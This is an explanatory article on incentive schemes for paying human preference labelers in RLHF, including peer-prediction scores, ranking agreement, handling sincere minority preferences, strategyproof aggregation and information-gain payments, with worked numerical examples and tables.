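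Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule that uses the links between comparisons. It needs three responses, X, Y and Z, and three labelers. Say that Ann compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Carla compares Z with X. Each reports +1 if she or he prefers the response named first and −1 otherwise. Ann's bonus-penalty payment is

(Ann's report × Ben's report) − (Ann's report × Carla's report).

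She earns 2 points if Ben's report matches hers and Carla's doesn't. She loses 2 if only Carla's matches, and gets nothing if Ben and Carla report the same.

If Ann prefers X to Y, she has some evidence that X is good and Y is poor. She knows nothing about Z, but Z now looks more likely to beat Y than to beat X. Ben is therefore more likely than Carla to report +1, so Ann should report +1 too. If she prefers Y, she should report −1 by the same reasoning.

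The argument assumes that preferences have a property called strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if people prefer X to Y more often than not, and Y to Z more often than not, they must prefer X to Z more often than they prefer X to Y or Y to Z. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models has this property. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it predicts that people prefer each response to the next one 73% of the time and the best to the worst 88% of the time. The proof also assumes that all responses are equally likely to win before anyone reads them.

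Suppose all six orderings of X, Y and Z are equally likely and every labeler gets any comparison right 75% of the time. If Ann prefers X to Y, Ben prefers Z to Y with probability 0.542 and Carla prefers Z to X with probability 0.458. Ann expects 2 × (0.542 − 0.458) = 0.167 points if she reports her preference honestly and −0.167 if she reports the opposite. This case doesn't quite satisfy strong transitivity, because accuracy doesn't rise with the distance between responses, but Chen and colleagues show that their rule still works.

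The correction can fail even when people's preferences put the responses in a consistent order. Chen and colleagues give an example in which people prefer each response to the next one 90% of the time but prefer the best to the worst only 60% of the time. An honest labeler would then lose about 0.21 points per comparison. This might happen with AI responses if the best and worst were so different in kind that people found them hard to compare.

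If the assumptions hold, labelers earn more when all are honest than in any other equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, except one. They earn the same if everyone reports the opposite of what they found, and no payment rule can prevent this tie without outside knowledge of how often each signal occurs. If everyone ignores the responses, they earn zero. Equilibria in which labelers use different strategies might pay more, but they would take elaborate coordination. The rule also requires the buyer to collect the linked comparisons, which multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six in Chen and colleagues' construction.

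The researchers tested the payment on an existing Japanese survey in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each of 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, they repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people, and calculated what her answers would have earned. About 76% of the women had a positive average payment, compared with roughly half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% had a positive average. The women's majority preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi but strongly transitive for only 69% of them, so the payment rule tolerated some failure of its assumption.

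Most of the remaining quarter would have lost points by reporting their real tastes. Reversing every answer reverses the sign of the score, so anyone with a negative average would have scored higher by reporting the opposite of what she liked. The comparison with random answers doesn't show this, but a labeler with unusual tastes might eventually notice it.

For music, the researchers used the listening records of 1,892 members of the site Last.fm. They kept the payment formula but chose the peers differently. A user gained if her answer about whether she listened to an artist matched a friend's and lost if it matched a non-friend's. About a third of the users listened to Lady Gaga, and for her the average payment was 0.37 with the real records and close to zero with random answers. For the Beatles, the average with the real records was 0.137. The incentive was weaker still for less popular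 artists, because a lone listener has no friend who also listens to the artist.

### Agreement on whole rankings

Labelers sometimes rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, score such rankings by how many pairs of responses two labelers put in the same order. For M responses, the score against one peer is

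(pairs in the same order) − (pairs in the opposite order) = M(M − 1)/2 − 2d,

where d, the Kendall's tau distance, is the number of pairs that the two labelers put in opposite orders. Four responses make six pairs. If one labeler ranks them W, X, Y, Z and another W, Y, X, Z, they disagree only on X and Y, so each earns 5 − 1 = 4 points. With nine responses, the score would run from −36 to 36.

This rule again scores plain agreement, with nothing subtracted. It rewards honesty on the assumption that, before anyone reads, every ordering of the responses is equally likely, and that each reader is more likely to see two responses in the right order than the wrong one. In the running example, p is then one half and q is higher, so p can never exceed q. A labeler who finds X better than Y then has no reason to expect her peers to say otherwise, and honesty gives her at least as good a chance of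 reaching any given score as misreporting. The rule also allows readers to differ in skill, unlike the 2024 rule for single comparisons.

Labelers could still earn the maximum score by all ranking the responses in the order displayed. To prevent this, the 2026 paper proposes shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each labeler. "Response 1" then no longer refers to the same response for every labeler, so a fixed ranking doesn't produce agreement. If labelers can tell the responses apart only by quality, ranking honestly earns the highest score, tied only with everyone reversing their honest rankings.

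In simulations with 25 labelers and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones at every level of the payment distribution. On the sushi rankings, the advantage was clear over most but not all of the distribution. The researchers also randomly swapped neighboring items in one person's sushi ranking, and the average score fell as the number of swaps rose. In a simulated comparison with alternatives including enforced agreement and the bonus-penalty payment, agreement on rankings was the most sensitive as the number of items grew.

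A buyer would choose between the two designs mainly by how the work is organized. Under the bonus-penalty payment, each labeler can compare a single pair. Ordinal agreement requires at least two people to order the same responses, but no third response has to link them. For both designs, researchers calculated what people would have earned for answers they had given for other reasons, so nobody had a chance to learn the payment rule and look for a way around it.

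### Labelers who see more than they can report

Most of these guarantees assume a labeler concludes A or B and then decides whether to say so. (Ordinal agreement is an exception, since its guarantee still holds when she knows more about the responses than her ranking shows.) But she might think A is slightly better, or much better, or better in tone but worse in accuracy, and she must still answer A or B. Frongillo and colleagues studied the case where a labeler knows more than she can report. Their labeler sees a number, such as her impression of an essay's quality, and reports "high" if it is above some threshold. The number is the sum of the true quality, which is the same for all readers, and her own error, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero.

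Suppose the buyer scores labelers by plain agreement and tells them all to use a threshold of 0.1. A labeler who sees 0.11 gives only a 48% chance that her peer is above 0.1, since he is likely to be closer to the overall average of zero. She therefore does better to report "low". If labelers like her switch, the threshold in use rises to perhaps 0.13, which gives the next group a reason to switch, and so on until everyone reports "low". A threshold below zero drifts downward in the same way. At exactly zero no labeler has a reason to switch, but the smallest error starts the drift. The usual analysis finds that a threshold of 0.1 works because it averages over all labelers on the same side. On average, those above the threshold give a 64% chance that a peer is also above it, and those below give a 69% chance that a peer is also below.

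Subtracting chance matches reverses this. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the threshold moves back toward zero from any finite starting point, and reports settle at half "high" and half "low". Frongillo and colleagues found that the threshold settles at the same point under the robust Bayesian truth serum and under a rule based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of answers reduces uncertainty about another. The answers stay informative, but the buyer can't choose the threshold. A teacher who wants to fail only the worst tenth of essays would get graders who fail half.

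For a choice between two responses in random order, the buyer wants an even split anyway, because zero means that the responses are equally good. The result matters more for finer scales. With three answers, such as "A better", "tie" and "B better", and points only for exact matches, labelers stop answering "tie" if the readers' errors are large enough, because those near the middle score better by picking a side. In the model, labelers keep using "tie" only if the variance of the readers' errors is at most about two-thirds of the variance of true quality.

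Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for more detail than the buyer needs and combining the answers afterward. If readers choose among four answers and earn points for neighboring matches as well as exact ones, they keep using all four even when their errors are large. The buyer can then split the answers into two groups at any of the three boundaries. This fits the preference scales that developers already use.

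It is uncertain how far real labelers would drift. The model assumes that they understand the scoring well enough to respond to small differences in expected points. The drift also depends on there being many close calls. When quality falls into two well-separated groups, good and bad, labelers scored by plain agreement can keep a stable threshold between them.

### Shortcuts that everyone shares

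The corrections remove the reward for always giving the same answer, but they still reward a rule that gives different answers on different pairs if other labelers follow it too. Picking the longer response is such a rule when the software shows the responses in random order. The table compares the corrected score (a match on the same pair minus a match across pairs) with and without random ordering.

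| | Longer response always called A | Responses in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reader, honest peer | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Picks the longer response, honest peer | 0 | 0.15 |
| Everyone picks the longer response | 0 | 0.5 |

When the responses are shown in random order, labelers who all pick the longer one match on every pair, and the correction subtracts only the same half point it subtracts from everyone. They score four times as high as honest labelers. Even without coordinating, a single labeler who picks the longer response scores higher than an honest one when the other labelers are honest, for the same reason that always writing A did under plain agreement. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

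The rules designed for comparisons can also reward labelers who don't read the responses. Length puts responses in a perfectly transitive order. If Ann, Ben and Carla all choose by length, Ann's expected bonus-penalty payment is 0.667, compared with 0.167 when all three read. Ordinal agreement gives its maximum score to labelers who all rank by length. Chen and colleagues name this as the largest limitation of their 2026 rule. They call such information a "cheap signal" and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions.

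A score calculated only from reports can't distinguish labelers who read perfectly from labelers who only measure length perfectly. Both groups agree on everything, so a rule that pays the first well has to pay the second just as well. But the buyer also has the responses, and can sort each pair so that the longer one is always A. Choosing by length then produces a constant answer, which the correction removes. This works only for habits the buyer has thought of, and sorting by length doesn't correct for a shared taste for bullet points or a confident tone. Rephrasing the responses could even out some of these features, but it might change what the labelers are supposed to judge.

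Labelers can also agree to judge by something unrelated to quality. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their reports on the first word of an essay, and doubt that any rule can completely prevent this. Two labelers might agree to prefer whichever response begins with the earlier letter of the alphabet. Shuffling the order of the responses doesn't stop them, because the first word moves with the response.

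An arbitrary code is harder to gain from than length, however, because it matches honest readers only half the time. If a fraction f of the labelers use the code and the rule draws peers at random, each of them expects a score of 0.5 × f, while an honest reader expects 0.125 × (1 − f). The code scores higher only if more than a fifth of the labelers use it. A few friends in a large pool would lose points by using it, provided that the buyer keeps them from being drawn as one another's peers too often. In a small team that labels every batch together, three or four people could be more than a fifth of the labelers.

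## When labelers have good reason to disagree

So far, one response in each pair has been better for every reader, so a disagreement meant that somebody had made a mistake. But with many preference labels, people can read carefully and disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose that A is brief and B is detailed, and that 70% of people sincerely prefer brief answers while 30% prefer detailed ones.

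### A sincere split of 70 to 30

If 70% of labelers prefer A, 30% prefer B, and all report honestly, plain agreement scoring with a random peer gives those who prefer A a match 70% of the time and those who prefer B a match 30% of the time. A labeler who prefers B could raise her rate to 70% by reporting A. If the rule compares her with the majority of a large group, she gets no points for honestly reporting B and would get full points for reporting A. Each labeler who switches to A also makes A more likely to match, which gives the others who prefer B more reason to switch.

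| Share of the minority who report A | Matches for an honest B report | Matches for an A report | Labels that favor A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Half | 15% | 85% | 85% | 1.73 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 100% | No finite value |

The last column is the difference in reward that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. When every label favors A, a larger difference always fits better, so training increases the difference until something else stops it.

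The size of A's lead matters when brevity competes with another quality, even though A wins at both 70% and 100%. If accuracy is worth 1.2 in reward, then with honest labels an accurate, detailed response beats an inaccurate, brief one by 0.35. Once half the minority has switched, the inaccurate response wins by about 0.5. Even if no one lies, a buyer can cause the same distortion by dismissing labelers who match their peers less than half the time, because this removes everyone who prefers B.

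A labeler has a reason to misreport only if she knows she is in the minority. Suppose the two responses differ in some less familiar way, and she thinks it equally likely that 70% of people prefer A and that 70% prefer B. If she prefers B, her own preference is some evidence that B is popular, and she expects a peer to choose it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. She then earns the most by reporting honestly, even though neither response is better. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that this kind of correlation between people can support a truthful equilibrium for purely subjective ratings. But a labeler who sees her scores after each batch will probably learn where her tastes are unusual.

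A score that subtracts chance matches can still penalize her for honesty. With the responses in random order, she scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per pair by honestly choosing the detailed response, and would score 0.2 by choosing the brief one. If the buyer sorts the pairs so that the brief response is always A, everyone scores zero whatever they report, so she no longer gains by misreporting, but labelers also earn nothing for reading the responses.

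### What the labels are for

Whether a buyer should reward consensus depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

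InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favored applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In extension, a label that departs from the designers' standard is a mistake, even if it is sincere, so it is reasonable to treat disagreement as noise. The best argument against paying for consensus is that labelers can all misread the instructions in the same way. Designers can detect this by comparing some labels with their own. Coyne considers this the natural check for extension, and agreement among labelers is a cheaper substitute for it.

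Consensus is most justified when labels are evidence about facts, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine. If readers are right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority of three is right 84% of the time. But scoring by agreement penalizes labelers with rare knowledge. A pharmacist who recognizes a common misconception about a drug will score lower than labelers who share it. Coyne makes a related argument about harm, drawing on the view that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how something would hurt them. A buyer who wants that knowledge has to look for people who have it and avoid penalizing them for being in the minority.

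If the labels are evidence about a community's preferences, the 70% is the finding, and a score that moves it toward 100% ruins the measurement. Coyne calls agreement measures "clearly out of place" here. Some people are good judges of what their community thinks, and matching rewards this skill, but a correct guess about the majority shows the buyer only which side is larger. These labelers could estimate the percentage instead.

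Labelers with authority are more like voters. Coyne describes them as a "mini-legislature". Their authority comes from being chosen at random or as a representative sample, and from the developer's consent to be bound by their decisions. He would use them for politically contested questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Majority rule is a common and often fair way to settle such questions, which is the best argument for letting the consensus prevail. But a legislature applies majority rule after its members have voted, and paying them to vote with the majority would corrupt the result. The buyer may still check that labelers read the material, as long as the check doesn't depend on how they vote.

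Real labeling projects often leave the labelers' role unclear. InstructGPT's labelers were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain some of the low agreement researchers report. He recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as extension for tone and evidence for factual accuracy. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts. His argument is philosophical and rests on how developers describe their methods. Nobody has yet shown experimentally how much clearer instructions would reduce disagreement.

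### What agreement rates show

The best-known agreement figures come from a 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, which predates today's systems and includes 64,832 judgments of paired summaries. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the study's labelers agreed 72% of the time, when guessing would produce 50%. The study's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussion, they agreed on about 95%.

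An agreement rate of 72% could mean that every pair has a right answer and each labeler, erring independently, picks it 83% of the time. It could also mean that nobody errs and tastes differ, with 83% of people preferring one response and 17% the other. The buyer can't use the rate alone to tell which is true. The increase to 95% after discussion suggests that the researchers had disagreed mostly because they overlooked things, although people also give way to colleagues.

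Gooding and Mansoor used the same data to test whether comparisons with high agreement make better training data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had high agreement, one had low agreement, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst. They also measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

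| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

They warn that models trained on high-agreement data may learn superficial traits. When they used the high-agreement reward model to train a small summarizer, two of three measures of overlap with reference summaries didn't improve. The table supports the warning only in part, since the high-agreement model did best on factual consistency, which isn't a superficial trait. The model trained on a random sample did well on every measure, so a buyer would have gained little from filtering the data.

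These results concern pairs of summaries. One pair in the data had 11 votes for each summary, and a pair like that gives the model little information about which one is better. Dropping labelers who are often outvoted is different because it removes a point of view, and Gooding and Mansoor didn't test it.

Newer work finds that even people who feel sure often disagree. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators judged each of 150 pairs and rated their own confidence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. If the two answers were equally common, 0.545 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 77% of pairs. Some disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose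 the same side only 68% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using such inconsistency to estimate how much of the variation is an artifact, and treating differences between people who answer consistently as real differences in preference.

Some projects still discard samples that labelers disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. Its annotators, a small group of PhD students, judged responses against explicit written criteria and reached an alpha of 0.701. Removing disputed samples is easier to defend here than when labelers are asked only which response is better, because written criteria settle in advance much of what people would otherwise disagree about.

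*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps or reverses each label after comparing it with the predictions of reward models instead of with other people's labels. Human judges agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one, compared with 69% and 57% for a filter built on a single older reward model. Most of the labels that the Skywork filter reversed were therefore probably errors, but the check can't show how many came from people with unusual tastes, because a judge with ordinary tastes would count those as errors too.

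### Labelers who want to steer the model

A labeler may care more about the finished model than about her points. If she is in the minority, she has a reason to exaggerate her preference instead of hiding it, which she can do by choosing the same kind of response throughout a batch. Suppose preferences are mild, so the 70% who prefer brevity choose the brief response in 60% of pairs, and the 30% who prefer detail choose the detailed one in 60%. Honest labels then favor brevity in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. If the minority always chooses the detailed response, this falls to 42% and the model learns that people prefer detail. If the majority exaggerates too, it rises to 70%, and nobody can tell from the labels that the preferences were mild.

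Standard RLHF is open to manipulation because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a stronger preference produces more consistent choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that the result changes continuously with the preference intensity people report, and that this lets them manipulate it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, connect preference learning with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A Borda voter can help her favorite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she likes the rival.

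*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers that works the same way. One cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. A balanced response has 0.5 units of each, and a detailed response has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' total satisfaction, which is 1 for the balanced response and 0.75 for the detailed one. If both labelers are honest, the developer chooses the balanced response and each gets 0.5. But if the first labeler answers as though she disliked warmth, her reports cancel the second labeler's. The developer then chooses the detailed response, which gives her 0.75 and the other labeler nothing.

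A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof treats choosing a model as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a voting rule that can select any of three or more options and never rewards misreporting must always follow one particular voter. If that voter wants something nobody else values, the other 99 labelers get almost nothing.

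The theorem doesn't predict typical losses. When labelers want similar things, following any one of them works well. The theorem also covers only labelers whose sole reward is the model they get, so it leaves open whether payments could help. Some models of the process have no such conflict. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties repeatedly select the data a system trains on, and neither can improve its long-run result by misreporting.

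Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and using medians. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature of a response, takes the median for every feature, and chooses a model cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose five labelers value detail at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average and the median are both 1. If the last labeler exaggerates and reports 30, the average rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

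Labelers can still have some incentive to misreport under this method because the estimates are uncertain. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per person, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The guarantee also assumes that satisfaction is a simple weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. In a language model, changing the length of responses tends to change other features too.

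A more serious problem for minorities is that the median resists exaggerated ratings by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere. Suppose 70% of labelers mildly like a certain kind of joke, at +1, and 30% strongly dislike it, at −5. The average is −0.8, so dropping the jokes would give the most satisfaction overall. The median is +1, so the method keeps them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that their method approaches the best model assumes that the median gets closer to the average as the number of labelers grows. In a lopsided split like this one, the gap remains however many labelers there are.

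### Weighting labelers by their record

Another approach gives more influence to labelers who have been accurate in the past. In the scheme that Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose, each labeler reports a probability that A is preferred, and everyone starts with a weight of 1. Once the outcome is known, the scheme updates the weight:

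new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α is a small number that controls how quickly weights change. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says so, and 0.3 if she exaggerates and reports 1. Honesty therefore preserves more of her weight.

The update formula has to be chosen carefully, because a cruder rule can reward labelers for misreporting their beliefs. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if the error is larger but no more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A labeler who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports it honestly and 0.6 if she reports 0.8. Hao and Duan also examine a common method that infers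 the truth from the labels and gives more weight to labelers close to that estimate. Labelers can gain weight under this method by siding with the majority, as they can under plain agreement.

Their own scheme needs an outcome from outside the group. In the 2026 version, workers answer questions such as whether a road is congested, and the platform later checks their answers against sensors in the pavement. This suits labels that are evidence about facts. In the 2024 version, the outcome is what customers turn out to prefer. If 70% of customers prefer brief answers and the outcome is one random customer's choice, a labeler who always reports her own preference for detail has an expected squared error of 0.7, against 0.3 for one who always reports a preference for brevity. With one pair per round and α at 0.1, the labeler who reports brevity has an expected weight about 67 times the other's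 after 100 rounds. The proof of honesty assumes that a labeler's own preference matches what she believes customers prefer, and this assumption fails for a minority.

Even for facts, the guarantee is weak until many rounds have passed. Hao and Duan prove that the weighted group will eventually predict almost as well as its most accurate member. But with 100 labelers and 100 weekly rounds, their bound allows an average squared error 0.46 higher than that member's. Someone who always reported 50% would have an average squared error of 0.25. The scheme did much better than the bound in the 2024 simulations, but those used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

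Hao and Duan's 2024 paper also finds that labelers misreport under a median rule, while Kleine Buening and colleagues use such a rule to encourage honesty. The results differ because the two papers assume labelers have different goals. In Hao and Duan's model, each labeler wants the system to use their report, so they all move toward a common answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers want a model they like, and under their assumptions a false report can hardly improve the model for the labeler who makes it.

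### Scores that allow for a minority

One simple remedy is to draw each labeler's peer from people who share her tastes. In the 70/30 example, honest labelers of both kinds would then match every time. But it is hard to form the groups. If the buyer groups people by age or country, a group might contain 60% who prefer detail, and its members who prefer brevity would match only 40% of the time. The buyer could instead group people by their past answers, but then labelers who all pick the longer response without reading would be grouped together and agree perfectly.

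A second remedy changes what counts as agreement, so that labelers with different tastes can still score one another. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues studied peer prediction for such labelers in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (2017). In the simplest case, a buyer who knows that two labelers have opposite tastes can count a difference between their answers as a match. If responses appear in random order, an honest labeler who prefers detail and a peer who prefers brevity will always give different answers on the same pair, and will do so half the time on different pairs. Her corrected score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as with a peer who shares her taste.

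This works only if the buyer knows how the two labelers' tastes are related. If he learned the relationship from an earlier batch that was labeled honestly, a labeler who starts imitating the majority scores −0.5. If he estimates it from the batch he is scoring, she scores 0.5 whether she imitates the majority or reports honestly, so she no longer has a reason to misreport but has no reason to be honest either.

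A third option is to ask each labeler which response she prefers and, separately, what share of the others will prefer A. The buyer trains the reward model on the first answer and scores only the second, for instance with the forecast formula of the robust Bayesian truth serum. A labeler who correctly forecasts 70% scores 0.49 points on average, whichever response she prefers. Someone who hasn't read the pair and says 50% averages 0.45, so she has little reason to read it. People who overestimate how many others share their taste would also score lower.

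Scoring only the forecast lets a labeler report any preference, including a careless or exaggerated one. The truth serum links the two answers by using her label to adjust another person's forecast. But if that forecast is already exactly 70%, moving it up or down makes it equally wrong, so she earns the same for reporting A or B.

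## Points for reducing the model's uncertainty

An information gain score gives a labeler points if her label made the model's predictions more certain, whatever other people answered. The same calculation works well for choosing which pairs to label, but it is a poor way to pay labelers. Its apparent advantages are that it seems fairer to a labeler with unusual tastes, who can earn points without anyone agreeing with her, and that it seems closer to what the buyer wants, which is a better model.

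### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. If the model gives A a probability p of being the better response, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls toward 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. In the running example, suppose the model has learned only that the longer response usually wins. It then assigns A a probability of 80% on every pair, so the entropy is 0.722 bits.

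Suppose the developer also tells the model that readers are right 75% of the time. An A label then raises the probability that A is better to 0.60/0.65 = 92.3%, and entropy falls to 0.391 bits. A B label lowers the probability to 0.20/0.35 = 57.1%, and entropy rises to 0.985 bits, because the model is now close to undecided. Honest readers report A on 65% of pairs and B on 35%, so the expected entropy after one label is

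0.65 × 0.391 + 0.35 × 0.985 = 0.599.

Information gain is the expected drop in the model's uncertainty, here 0.722 − 0.599 = 0.123 bits. This average can't be negative if the model's assumptions about its labelers are right, even though more than a third of the labels here make the model less certain.

### Doubt that more labels can't remove

A model may be unsure what the next labeler will say because it has seen too few similar pairs, or because people really do answer such pairs differently. *RewardUQ*, a study of uncertainty in reward models from ETH Zurich, sets out the usual way of separating the two:

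entropy of the next label = information gain + average entropy that would remain if the model knew the truth.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more labels can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, most reward models attribute all aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the label and treat the reward itself as fixed.

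In the running example, the next label is A with probability 65%, which gives an entropy of 0.934 bits. Knowing which response was better would still leave 0.811 bits, because readers err a quarter of the time. The difference is again 0.123 bits.

When labelers sincerely split 70 to 30 on a pair and the model has learned that split, the entropy of the next label is still 0.881 bits, but the information gain is zero. A buyer who looked only at total uncertainty would keep paying for labels on that pair and learn nothing more.

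### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

The number that an ordinary reward model gives a response doesn't show how many labels support it. The most common remedy is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several copies of the model from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions differ. Imagine two pairs of responses for which the copies give response A, on average, a 50% chance of being preferred. On the first pair, every copy predicts 50%. The predictions agree that the choice is close, so the information gain from a label is zero. On the second pair, half the copies predict 95% and half predict 5%. Each copy's prediction has an entropy of only 0.286 bits, so a label that showed which copies were right would have an information gain of up to 0.714 bits.

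Training many full copies of the model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually share one language model and train only small output networks on top of it, called heads, or lightweight adapters that adjust its layers. They can also use dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, and measure how much the prediction varies between runs. A Bayesian approximation works with a single head. It finds the best weights and fits a bell curve around them that is narrow where many labels constrain the weights and wide where few do. The estimated uncertainty is therefore larger for a response with unfamiliar features.

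*RewardUQ* compares these four approaches on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though it tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion. Its main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The language model's size and prior training mattered most. Methods that trained only a head did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. Larger models gained less than expected in the ranking because they were more often overconfident.

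An ensemble can also exaggerate uncertainty. Only the gap between the two responses' rewards matters, so two copies can agree completely about a pair even if one gives both responses much higher rewards. A developer who measured the spread for each response separately would find a large disagreement. The ETH researchers add a penalty that keeps rewards near zero, and note that developers often overlook this step.

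The comparison tests the estimates, but not whether using them improves a language model. A rough estimate may be good enough for choosing pairs, which only have to be more informative than average. Payment needs more consistent estimates, because if labelers earned points per bit, the same label could earn a different amount after the developer replaced one reasonable estimation method with another.

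### Choosing which pair to label

The buyer can calculate information gain before anyone labels a pair and use it to choose which pair to label next. If labelers are right 75% of the time, a label yields 0.189 bits on a pair where the model gives A a 50% chance, 0.123 bits at 80%, and 0.037 bits at 95%, so he would start with the pairs at 50%. A labeler can't influence the calculation by misreporting on the pair, because it averages over both answers she might give.

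*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this kind of selection on a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 heads predicted the choice on every pair, and the method requested a label for the pair whose predictions had the highest variance. Variance identifies the same kind of uncertainty as the entropy-based measure. It is high when half the heads predict 95% and half predict 5%, and zero when they all predict 50%.

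In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because nobody could usefully choose between them. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

In conventional RLHF, the developer collects every label before training begins. The method matched the performance of this approach with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. Choosing which pairs to label explains only part of this tenfold gain, because a version that chose pairs at random but updated the models after every 64 labels also did much better than conventional RLHF. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold gain at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

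In the experiment, a larger reward model trained on human feedback made every choice in place of human labelers, and it also judged the finished language models. The result is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters. But because the experiment involved no labeler effort or points, it gives no evidence about what would happen if labelers earned points for the uncertainty they removed.

### Paying for the change after the label

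Points can be awarded only after the label arrives, and they depend on which label it is. The obvious rule gives a labeler one point for every bit by which her label lowers the model's entropy. In the running example, an A earns 0.331 points and a B loses 0.263. These amounts are calculated from the example's assumptions, not measured. If readers are right 75% of the time, a B label makes the model less certain whenever the model puts the probability of A above about 63%. Between 50% and about 63%, a B label lowers entropy, but by less than an A label does. The rule therefore gives labelers more points for confirming what the model already predicts.

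The buyer might instead pay for the size of the change, in whichever direction it goes. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a label moves the probability that A is better from p to p′, the divergence is

p′ × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

For a B label this is 0.571 × log₂(0.571/0.8) + 0.429 × log₂(0.429/0.2) = 0.194 bits. For an A label it is 0.085 bits. Labelers no longer lose points for contradicting the model's prediction, but they now earn more by contradicting it than by agreeing with it. The table gives the average points per pair for four habits.

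| The labeler's habit | Paid for lower entropy | Paid for the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Always writes A | 0.331 | 0.085 |
| Always writes B | −0.263 | 0.194 |
| Flips a coin | 0.034 | 0.139 |

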